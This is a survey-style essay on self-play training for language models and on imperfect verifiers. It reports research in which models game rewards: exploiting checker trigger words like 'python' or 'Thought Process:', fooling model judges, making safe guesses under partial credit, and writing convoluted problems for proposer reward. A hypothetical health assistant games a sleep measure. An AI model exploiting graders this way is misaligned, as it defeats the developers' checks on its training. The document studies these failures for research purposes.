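Label accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. Using GPT-4o as the reference makes the exact levels uncertain, but the decline is clear. Because the filter holds agreement in the same range every round, a growing share of the reward went to wrong answers. This is amplification in the sense used here, and test scores rose during the same three rounds. Label accuracy fell partly because the questions got harder. The solver from round one correctly answered 59% of that round's questions but only 47% of the third round's.

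Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the eventual decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6B parameters, began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. These results rule out a single level of label accuracy at which all models start to decline, but wrong labels could still be the main cause, because a small model may tolerate fewer mistakes.

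### Questions that have no answer

R-Zero's reward has a weakness that doesn't depend on the labels. If a question leaves out a necessary fact, the solver has to guess and its answers vary, so the proposer gets about as much reward as it would for a hard but sound question.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's own filter, 27.6% were valid. The filter discards questions on which the solver's answers mostly agree, and many of those are easy and valid. In the fifth round, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

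The filter was still useful in the short run. In Huang and colleagues' tests, removing it lowered the average score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points in general reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training the 4B model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The first version included 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol repaired for the second. The model scored 46.2% before training, 46.5% after training on the first version, and 49.9% after training on the second. So the invalid questions prevented nearly all of the gain, though a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol may have improved the questions in other ways while repairing them.

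Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds, and its score dropped to 34.6%, well below the untrained model's. By then, whatever started the decline, wrong answers were a bigger problem than invalid questions. About half of the questions were valid, but the solver's majority answer was right on only 2% of those, counting missing answers as wrong.

The questions also became more repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the solver's training set in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it missed questions that posed the same task in different words. It split the largest type into 22 groups and penalised each as if it were small.

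R-Quest, Li and colleagues' replacement, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-play, a question counts as invalid if at least five of nine responses reject it. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the proposer gets no reward if the copy finds that any of them poses the same task. If a fraction q of the batch poses the same task as a given question, that question passes this check with a probability of about (1 − q)⁸, or 43% when q is 10% and 6% when q is 30%.

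R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round. It collapsed late in the run without the validity check and declined more mildly without the novelty check. *R-Diverse* (2026), which also targets hidden repetition in R-Zero, reports an average that rose in all five of its rounds, from 49.2% to 56.5%, but five rounds is a short test of stability. For its own stability, R-Quest needed a stronger model's labels at the start, and a tenth of each round's solver training replayed that initial material.

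### Changing the gate and the rewards separately

R-Zero and Absolute Zero differ in their rewards, filters and subject matter, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and the data gate separately, using a 4B Qwen model that both wrote and solved the problems.

The solver had to predict a program's output. It was rewarded either for matching Python's output or by the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. With the gate on, each program had to pass the same two-run test as in Absolute Zero. With the gate off, any proposal that the software could read as a task was accepted.

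They repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operators, two whole-number variables and a whole-number output. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 3 and y is −5. The language was not in the model's original training data, and no expression can give two different outputs for the same inputs.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
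|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Own agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Own agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Own agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Own agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |

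In Python, all three runs with the gate learned, while all four without it ended near zero, even when both rewards used true outputs. The runs with the gate also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, and the runs without it got worse at both.

The results in the artificial language are less clear. Without the gate, only the solvers that graded themselves got worse, while those with true rewards stayed near the starting level. The gains with the gate are also modest. Each figure comes from 150 test problems, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so a rise from 53% to 60% is weak evidence of learning. The falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be due to chance.

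### Two routes to collapse

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement can collapse in either language, much as majority-vote training does on fixed problems. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16. Once all the answers match, they earn the same reward, so the updates stop and the solver can't recover. In the Python runs, the gap between reward and accuracy reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps.

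A solver with true rewards failed only in Python, because Python programs can have more than one correct output. For instance, a program that turns a set of three words into a list can print them in a different order each time it runs. If all six orders were equally likely, even a perfect solver would match the recorded output only one time in six. Without the two-run gate, such programs filled the training pool and the reward stopped being informative. The gate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the example program would still pass one time in six.

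This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it explains less well why accuracy fell from 14% to almost nothing. Pure noise should have left accuracy roughly unchanged, so training must also have reinforced something harmful.

Among the self-graded solvers in Python, the one whose proposer had access to true outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner, better-defined programs, on which the 16 answers agree faster. The true outputs influenced the problems but not the solver's reward, so they only made it easier for the answers to agree. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards did well.

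The paradox rests on one pair of runs, and it concerns speed because both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the solver did better with the grounded proposer, finishing at 38% against 18%. Each run would have to be repeated several times to show that the effect is not due to chance.

### Loosening the gate in steps

Pu and colleagues then tried seven settings between a strict gate and an open one, with both roles grading themselves. Every valid program still entered training, and each failed program entered with a fixed probability, called the *leak rate*.

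At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. The average score on a broader test that included other tasks was 33%, slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

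The leak rate can understate how much bad material gets in, because the effect also depends on how many of the proposer's programs fail. A 40% leak makes failed programs 9% of those admitted if a fifth of all programs fail, but 78% if nine-tenths fail. Work on fixed problem sets has found that training tolerates a moderately unreliable checker, but in that setting the checker's errors can't change the next batch of problems.

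Keeping the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak did not help either. Accuracy was 42% by step 450, compared with 67% under a strict gate. Surprisingly, this was also much worse than the run that leaked 5% from the start. Either a late leak does more damage than an early one, or single runs vary a great deal. If runs vary that much, the exact thresholds are hard to trust.

Late in training, the strict gate admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs to the pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until step 440, when it stopped improving. A looser gate provided more usable problems only after training had collapsed.

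### Valid problems that are no use

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which wrong answers can't earn reward. The solver writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. The aim was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed theorems as possible. For each theorem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one, and it earned more reward when the solver's success rate was low but above zero.

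Over a long run, the proposer drifted towards convoluted statements. Eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one part of "A or B or C or D" proves the whole statement, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding a part that can be proved. Such statements can have exactly the success rate that earns the proposer a high reward while teaching little mathematics.

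Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the *guide*, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. The guide scored each new problem for clarity and for relevance to its target. They multiplied the proposer's original reward by this score, so the proposer got little reward for a messy problem, even one that matched the solver's ability well. With the guide, the problems stayed close to the targets in length and form.

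| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer not trained | Fewer than without the guide |
| No guide, and proposer not shown the unsolved theorems | No more than with ordinary training |

Bailey and colleagues estimated the ceilings by fitting a curve to each run, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. The guide's benefit of 1.6 points is small by that standard, but it appeared at every stage of the run. The version without a guide solved fewer targets even though it supplied more solvable practice problems. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more than the guide did.

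With the full method, a 7B model eventually solved more of the theorems than a 671B model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it trained on those same theorems and got credit for any it solved during training.

The guide is a language model that judges the generated problems. The researchers read those problems during a long trial run, noted the flaws and adjusted the guide's instructions to penalise them. A flaw could still go unpenalised if they didn't notice it or if it appeared only in a longer run.

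The solver's training method mattered too. With one common method, the solver soon gave nearly the same proof every time, so it either always solved a given problem or never did. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play gave almost no improvement over ordinary training.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

When only exact answers are rewarded, a learner often gets no reward at first, and partial credit is a natural remedy. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how partial credit can mislead a model both as problem writer and as solver. In the simplest set-up, an 8B model that handles images and text wrote small physical scenes, a simulator ran them, and the model predicted quantities such as an object's later position or starting speed. The solver earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the correct value.

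| Task | Average reward | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens next | 0.373 | 0% |
| Work out the starting conditions | 0.664 | 6.6% |
| Work out a physical property | 0.787 | 5.4% |

The solver had found safe guesses. It answered 746 times that an object started at rest, and 145 times it chose the middle value on a list. The proposer's reward, like R-Zero's, was highest when the solver's average score was one half. If four wrong predictions earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their average is 0.5, and the proposer gets the maximum reward for a problem the solver never got right. Under exact scoring, the average would be 0 and the proposer would get nothing.

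The simulator was accurate throughout, but the rule that turned its output into a reward was flawed. Grounding training in an accurate source is therefore not enough if the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing.

In the full PhysEvolve system, the simulator runs each scene and produces a multiple-choice question about the outcome. Some questions require a second run with an object removed. The model is rewarded only for choosing the right option. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 54.9% on questions about thrown objects, and from 20.0% to 44.4% on one task about steering a ball into a pit. Overall gains were much smaller, at 0.6 points on two of the three test sets and 2.5 points on the other.

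The partial-credit version did not collapse. It lost half a point on one test set and outscored the full system on another, which consists of questions about real videos. Hu and colleagues changed the tasks and the scoring together, so their results show that partial credit rewarded wrong answers, but not how much of the difference in test scores it caused.

### Does filtering matter more than reward design?

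Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data determines whether self-play is stable, and that a better reward can't make up for a missing gate. Their Python results are striking, but they tried only two rewards for each role. The proposer's reward, as they define it, is highest when no attempt solves the problem, whereas Absolute Zero's is zero in that case. A proposer graded on its own claims could get the maximum reward by claiming a false output for an easy program. Training might have stayed stable longer without the gate under other rewards.

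In the artificial language, the solver's reward did determine whether accuracy collapsed. Pu and colleagues reply that an interpreter that can't produce ambiguous outputs already serves the same function as the gate. This is reasonable, but it supports only the narrower claim that a true reward is enough to avoid collapse when every problem has exactly one answer.

The gate is also a form of grounding, because it runs the code. Even in the gated run where both roles graded themselves, running the programs in Python determined which ones had a stable output. The solver did not receive that output, so it could reach 67% only if agreement mostly favoured the right answer. This kind of gate can't correct a confident majority that is wrong about a valid program.

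R-Zero, by contrast, filters questions using only the solver's agreement with itself, and this filter raised the share of invalid questions. The information a filter uses about the problems therefore matters more than whether a loop has a filter. Li and colleagues' validity check improved after learning from a stronger model's labels, but it still made errors. By the tenth round, it rejected 86% of invalid questions in a held-out test, and its average accuracy over valid and invalid questions was 73%.

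Training can still fail when the filter is sound and the reward is correct. When Hu and colleagues stopped training the proposer role and trained the same model only as a solver, its accuracy on the real-video questions fell from 54% before training to 15%, and most of its responses no longer contained a readable answer. This happened even though the simulator had checked every problem and every reward. Chen and colleagues describe a similar result from training on code with a verifiable reward, where accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

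Pu and colleagues' main runs used one 4B model, lasted at most 700 steps and had no reported repeats. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run also did well for hundreds of steps before it declined, so some of the gated runs might have failed later. A more direct test of the claim would compare three gates that admit the same number of programs: one that runs the code, one that relies on the model's own opinion and one that chooses at random. If only the first prevented collapse, the benefit would come from the information Python provides rather than from filtering itself.

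## Experiments on how much outside checking is needed

Running each program in Python kept self-play stable in Pu and colleagues' experiments, even when the model graded its own answers. David Silver, a lead author of the AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton make a much broader case for outside information in a 2025 essay on what they call the "era of experience", arguing that an AI system's rewards should come from the effects of its actions in the world rather than from judgements people make in advance. One of their examples is a health assistant that observes whether its user's sleep improves, according to the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward*. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that their first example of a system from this era is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that learned mathematics by repeatedly submitting proofs to formal proof-checking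 software.

### What each kind of check misses

Every practical source of grounding establishes something narrower than the true objective.

| Source | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Who won | Mistakes that neither player punished, and positions that never arose |
| Known answers | Whether the final answer matches | Right answers in an unexpected form, and bad reasoning that ends in a right answer |
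| Running code | Whether a program passes the tests | Bugs on inputs that nobody tested |
| Formal proof checker | Whether a proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem |
| Measurement or simulation | The value of the measured quantity | Effects outside the measurement or the simulator's model |
| Human labels | What the labeller believed | Errors that the labeller can't see |

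*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of how often such checks fail. Software that compares mathematical answers mostly errs by rejecting right ones. Four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equal to the reference answer but written differently, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Code tests tend to err by accepting wrong answers. An automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

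An audit of five formal-mathematics benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. Proof-checking software can't detect either kind of fault, because it checks only the proof it receives. Human labels can also be unreliable. In one sample of questions about databases, 62% had annotation errors.

Language models that act as judges usually accept too many wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

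### When a faulty checker reverses learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how bad a checker can be before training makes a model worse. A checker's *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their result depends on the difference:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

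As in Pu and colleagues' experiments, training compares each answer's reward with its group's average. The share of wrong answers, w, then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when J is negative.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right, and compare three checkers.

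| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Verdicts that are correct | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | +0.3 | 69% | Accuracy rises |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 74% | No consistent change |
| C | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | 73% | Accuracy falls |

Checker C gives more correct verdicts than checker A because it rejects most answers and most answers are wrong. But right answers score 0.10 on average under checker C, below the average of 0.19 for all answers, so training makes right answers rarer. A developer who compared the two by verdict accuracy would therefore choose checker C, which is the worse one for training.

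Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. False positives (wrong answers accepted as right) did more damage than J alone would suggest. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

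In theory, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy if the model sometimes produces a right answer at the start, but this can take a long time. When half the answers are right, a model trained with a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones learns at about 41% of the speed it would with a perfect checker. Late in training, cutting the share of wrong answers to a tenth multiplies the total training time by about three with a perfect checker, but by about ten with one that sometimes rejects right answers.

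The same calculation applies to majority voting. In the earlier example, eight of the 16 answers agree on a mistake and six are right. The vote accepts none of the right answers and eight of the ten wrong ones, so J is −0.8. If the group of eight is right instead, J is +1. An average over many problems can therefore hide the problems where the checker favours wrong answers. A checker with a J of 0.9 on 95% of problems and −0.5 on the rest has an average J of 0.83, but training on the remaining 5% still moves the model towards wrong answers.

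### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate considerable random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. They added noise by reversing, with a set probability, every test result for a group of answers to the same problem. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell about two points at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

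Reversing every result in a group also reverses the update from that group. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, before the training method's other adjustments. At 20% noise, the average update is 60% as strong and points in the same direction. Noise that changes the ranking within a group is more harmful. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891.

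They drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the model couldn't learn to produce answers that would benefit from them. But a model can learn to exploit a consistent fault. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. On a hard problem, 0.5% of the model's answers are right, and another 1% are wrong but contain the phrase. J is about 0.99, close to perfect. But under Rad and colleagues' equations, when a checker rewards several kinds of answer equally, the kind that starts out most common eventually takes over. Here, that kind is wrong answers containing the phrase, so accuracy falls to zero. The phrase may also spread to easier problems, because the checker accepts it on every problem, while each right answer works on only one.

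In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested faults like this on sums of decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, the larger of their two main models reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted every answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. The model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but to use "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and then guessed the output.

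Faults that made the checker reject right answers did less harm, even when they were extreme. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the right one, as an imprecise measuring instrument might. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost everything, and accuracy stopped improving. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to even worse results, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. A plausible reason is that errors on both sides partly cancel, while one-sided errors push every estimate the same way.

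Models can learn to exploit faults in the model judges used to train them. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge gave credit for phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and that after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues trained models with two judges that predicted test results without running the code. The run with a 30B judge peaked at 0.871, while the one with a 4B judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined as the judge's rewards rose. Each result comes from a single run, so it's unclear which differences between the judges mattered.

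Training may also leave an exploitable fault unexploited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary code tests that passed some incorrect programs. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow during training, and accuracy on new problems barely fell. However, close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a small set of tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half the problem.

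### How often a reliable check has to step in

A reliable check may be impractical to use on every answer, so Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one. The next table combines their results with others from Gupta and Joshi's survey and from an earlier study of a model that graded itself.

| Training problem | Amount of reliable checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
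| Late decline in a self-grading model | 1% of prompts | Decline prevented |
| Collapse under majority voting | 20% of problems, chosen at random | Collapse |
| Collapse under majority voting | 20% of problems, carefully targeted | Collapse prevented |
| Plateau caused by a faulty checker | Every tenth step | Mostly a delay |
| Collapse caused by "python" | Every tenth step | Collapse, slightly later |
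| Collapse caused by "python" | Every second step | Collapse prevented |

The percentage of outside checking a system needs depends on how strongly the faulty reward pushes the model away from right answers, and on whether the reliable checks cover the cases where errors occur.

Even when alternation worked, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the perfect checker provided nearly all the training signal. Alternation therefore repairs performance without removing the fault, which could matter if the reliable checks later stopped.

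An unreliable outside check can help if the system uses it cautiously. In one study in the survey, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool approved were right, but using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the verdicts as a strict filter made training worse, probably because the filter discarded too many right answers.

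### When checking is easier than solving

The arithmetic puzzle in He and colleagues' self-grading study was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 8 can reach a target of 29 with 3 × 7 + 8.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Both became more accurate than models trained with a reward for confidence. A 1.7B model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two grading prompts. The 1.7B model without that training succeeded with only one of them.

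The verdicts in this experiment came from the model and added no outside information, although He and colleagues present it as an example of external reward. A calculator could have checked every solution perfectly. The experiment therefore supports a narrower point, that self-grading is safer on tasks where the model makes few grading errors that training can exploit. One arithmetic puzzle can't show how many useful tasks are like this. Judging a medical plan, for instance, may require nearly as much knowledge as writing one.

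They also argue that a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable however capable the model becomes. This is true of the software, but a more capable model may find gaps in the tests or in the formal statement. Model judges can become less reliable as the model they judge becomes more capable. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

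### Filtering a model's own data

Outside checking can also determine which of its own outputs a model trains on, without giving each one a reward. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, a fixed outside verifier discards some of it, and the model trains on the rest. In the paper's mathematical model, the task is to estimate the coefficients of a straight-line relationship. The verifier has its own estimate of those coefficients and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

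Filtering removes some of the random error in the model's data, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. Yi and colleagues prove that with enough data in later rounds, the model converges on that estimate, including any error in it. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. The table shows the model's distance from the true value for three starting estimates.

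| Rounds | Starting at 14 | Starting at 8 | Starting at 10.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same verifier steadily improves the first model and harms the third. The second improves for two rounds and then gets worse, so an early gain doesn't guarantee that further rounds will help.

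Yi and colleagues tested outside checking with a model that generated images of handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, image quality got much worse. The best verifier had learned from all 60,000 real images, so the generator was recovering information that the verifier already had. With weaker verifiers, image quality stopped improving early or declined.

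In a similar experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and a filter kept those that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. The final test used the same measure as the filter, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the summaries improved in other ways.

### Keeping a judge up to date

A learned judge may be the only practical check on proofs and essays. Several systems try to keep such a judge accurate by linking it to results that software can confirm. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model comments on each step of its own reasoning and predicts whether its final answer is right. It earns reward as a critic when the known answer shows that this prediction was correct.

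A critic can earn this reward by giving the right verdict but citing a fault that doesn't exist. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) addresses this by having the model revise its answer several times using the criticism. The reward for the criticism increases with the number of correct revisions. An invented fault is less likely to lead to a correct revision, although a capable model might correct its answer without the critic's help.

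*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies a related idea to written proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Training alternates between a verifier that looks for faults and a generator that tries to write proofs without them. A further check, *meta-verification*, reduces how often the verifier invents faults. As proofs become harder to judge, the system uses more computation to verify them and turns the results into new training labels, without human annotation. The resulting model performs strongly in competition mathematics. But, as with voting among copies of a model, extra computation doesn't help if every verification attempt overlooks the same gap in a proof.

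*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, adds a self-critique to a reward for right answers. The critic is a copy of the model, updated only occasionally, that compares the reasoning in pairs of answers. Its share of the reward depends on a constant, α. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the critic adds between 0 and α, then any α below 1 guarantees that a right answer outscores a wrong one. The critic can still favor bad reasoning, but this can only change the ranking between two right answers or two wrong ones.

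*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge and introduces its grading criteria one at a time. A frozen judge can't drift along with the model it grades, but its faults also go uncorrected, and the model can find them at any point in training. Freezing a judge is therefore riskier than freezing a set of answers, as Shafayat and colleagues did, because the judge will also score kinds of output that nobody anticipated.

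Repairing a judge's known faults helps, much as adding ring positions helped KataGo. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained judges to reject the meaningless outputs that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses of that kind, but a new search found outputs that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

### Accurate measurements of the wrong thing

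Silver and Sutton's proposal removes the errors people make in predicting what will work, but somebody still has to decide what to measure. A health assistant rewarded for the hours of sleep that a wristband records might recommend sedatives, which could increase recorded sleep without improving health. It might also learn that the wristband counts lying motionless as sleep. A more accurate wristband would fix that problem, but the assistant might still recommend sedatives.

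Silver and Sutton suggest that feedback from users could adjust which measurements count. This would catch harms that users notice, but it would also bring back some of the human judgement the proposal was meant to replace. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that a theory built around reward leaves out the fact that people learn much of what they know from one another through language.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical question-answering that provides some evidence for the concern about poor measures. Judges scored answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge largely avoided this. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts, because the criteria left out much of what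 made an answer good.

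## Training against varied opponents: experiments and large runs

The other main remedy is to change the learner's opponents rather than the scoring. Playing against old versions of itself, as in fictitious play, helps a program retain the ability to beat earlier strategies. Exposing mistakes that all its copies share requires opponents that differ more deeply, so researchers have also tried varying the players' objectives and evaluators.

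### Past versions and OpenAI Five

The simplest method is to save old versions of a program and use them as opponents. OpenAI did this when it trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the newest version played itself in 80% of its training games and past versions in the other 20%.

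Each past version has a score, q, and the chance of choosing it, p, is proportional to e^q. When the current program beats a past version, that version's score falls by 0.01/(Np), where N is the number of saved versions. The score doesn't change if the current program loses. With 100 equally likely versions, one defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1% less likely to be chosen again. Over time, the program plays more of these games against versions that can still beat it.

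OpenAI also varied the conditions of each game, including the characters ("heroes"), their equipment and their starting strength. Roshan, a powerful monster, easily beat the early agents. If its health had stayed fixed, they would have learned to avoid it and kept underestimating their chances even after they had become strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that even weak agents sometimes succeeded.

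In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 of those teams. Its wins included 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot first lost after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, which also quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that nobody had found an easy exploit. But one team beat it ten times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI had switched off the bot's learning, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes teams repeating whatever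 had worked, with winning streaks of up to ten games. A streak that long is very unlikely to be luck, so the team probably had a reliable strategy, exceptional skill or both.

These matches are good evidence that the program had no weakness most players could find in four days. They were a less demanding test than the attacks on KataGo, in which a trained attacker could query the program's network and play far more games. OpenAI Five also supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which limited the situations people could create. The public did not play a comparable program trained without past versions, so the results can't show how much those versions helped.

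### One round of the oracle method

Past versions are useful opponents only if training uses them in sensible proportions. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed *policy-space response oracles* to choose those proportions. The method keeps a population of policies, records how each does against the others, and calculates a mixture of them to train against. A new policy learns to beat that mixture and joins the population. (The "oracle" is the training run that finds this reply.)

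Suppose the population in a symmetric zero-sum game contains policies A, B and C. The first three rows of the table give each policy's average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| D, the new reply | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The equilibrium mixture plays A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, and all three policies average exactly 0 against it. Training against this mixture produces D, which averages

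0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20

The old mixture therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.20. Adding D to the table changes the equilibrium to 20% A, 60% B and 20% D. C drops out because it would average −0.20 against this mixture. The next round trains a reply to the new mixture, and the process stops when no reply can gain anything.

If C had been the newest version and the only opponent in training, B would have scored +0.4 and D only +0.2. Training would then have favoured a return to B, which the population already contained. Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods differ from theirs only in the mixture of opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives repeated best replies, and equal weights give fictitious play.

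If every reply is an exact best reply, the method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Neural networks find only approximate best replies, so even if a round of training finds no reply that beats the mixture, one may still exist.

Dropping C also means that later policies get no practice against it and may forget how to beat it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried giving every policy a small minimum share of the games. Another problem is that the table takes a lot of computation. With 20 policies per player, it has 400 entries for two players and 3.2 million for five.

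Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation from the method, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to use less experience to find replies. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the policies as code that people can read.

### AlphaStar's league

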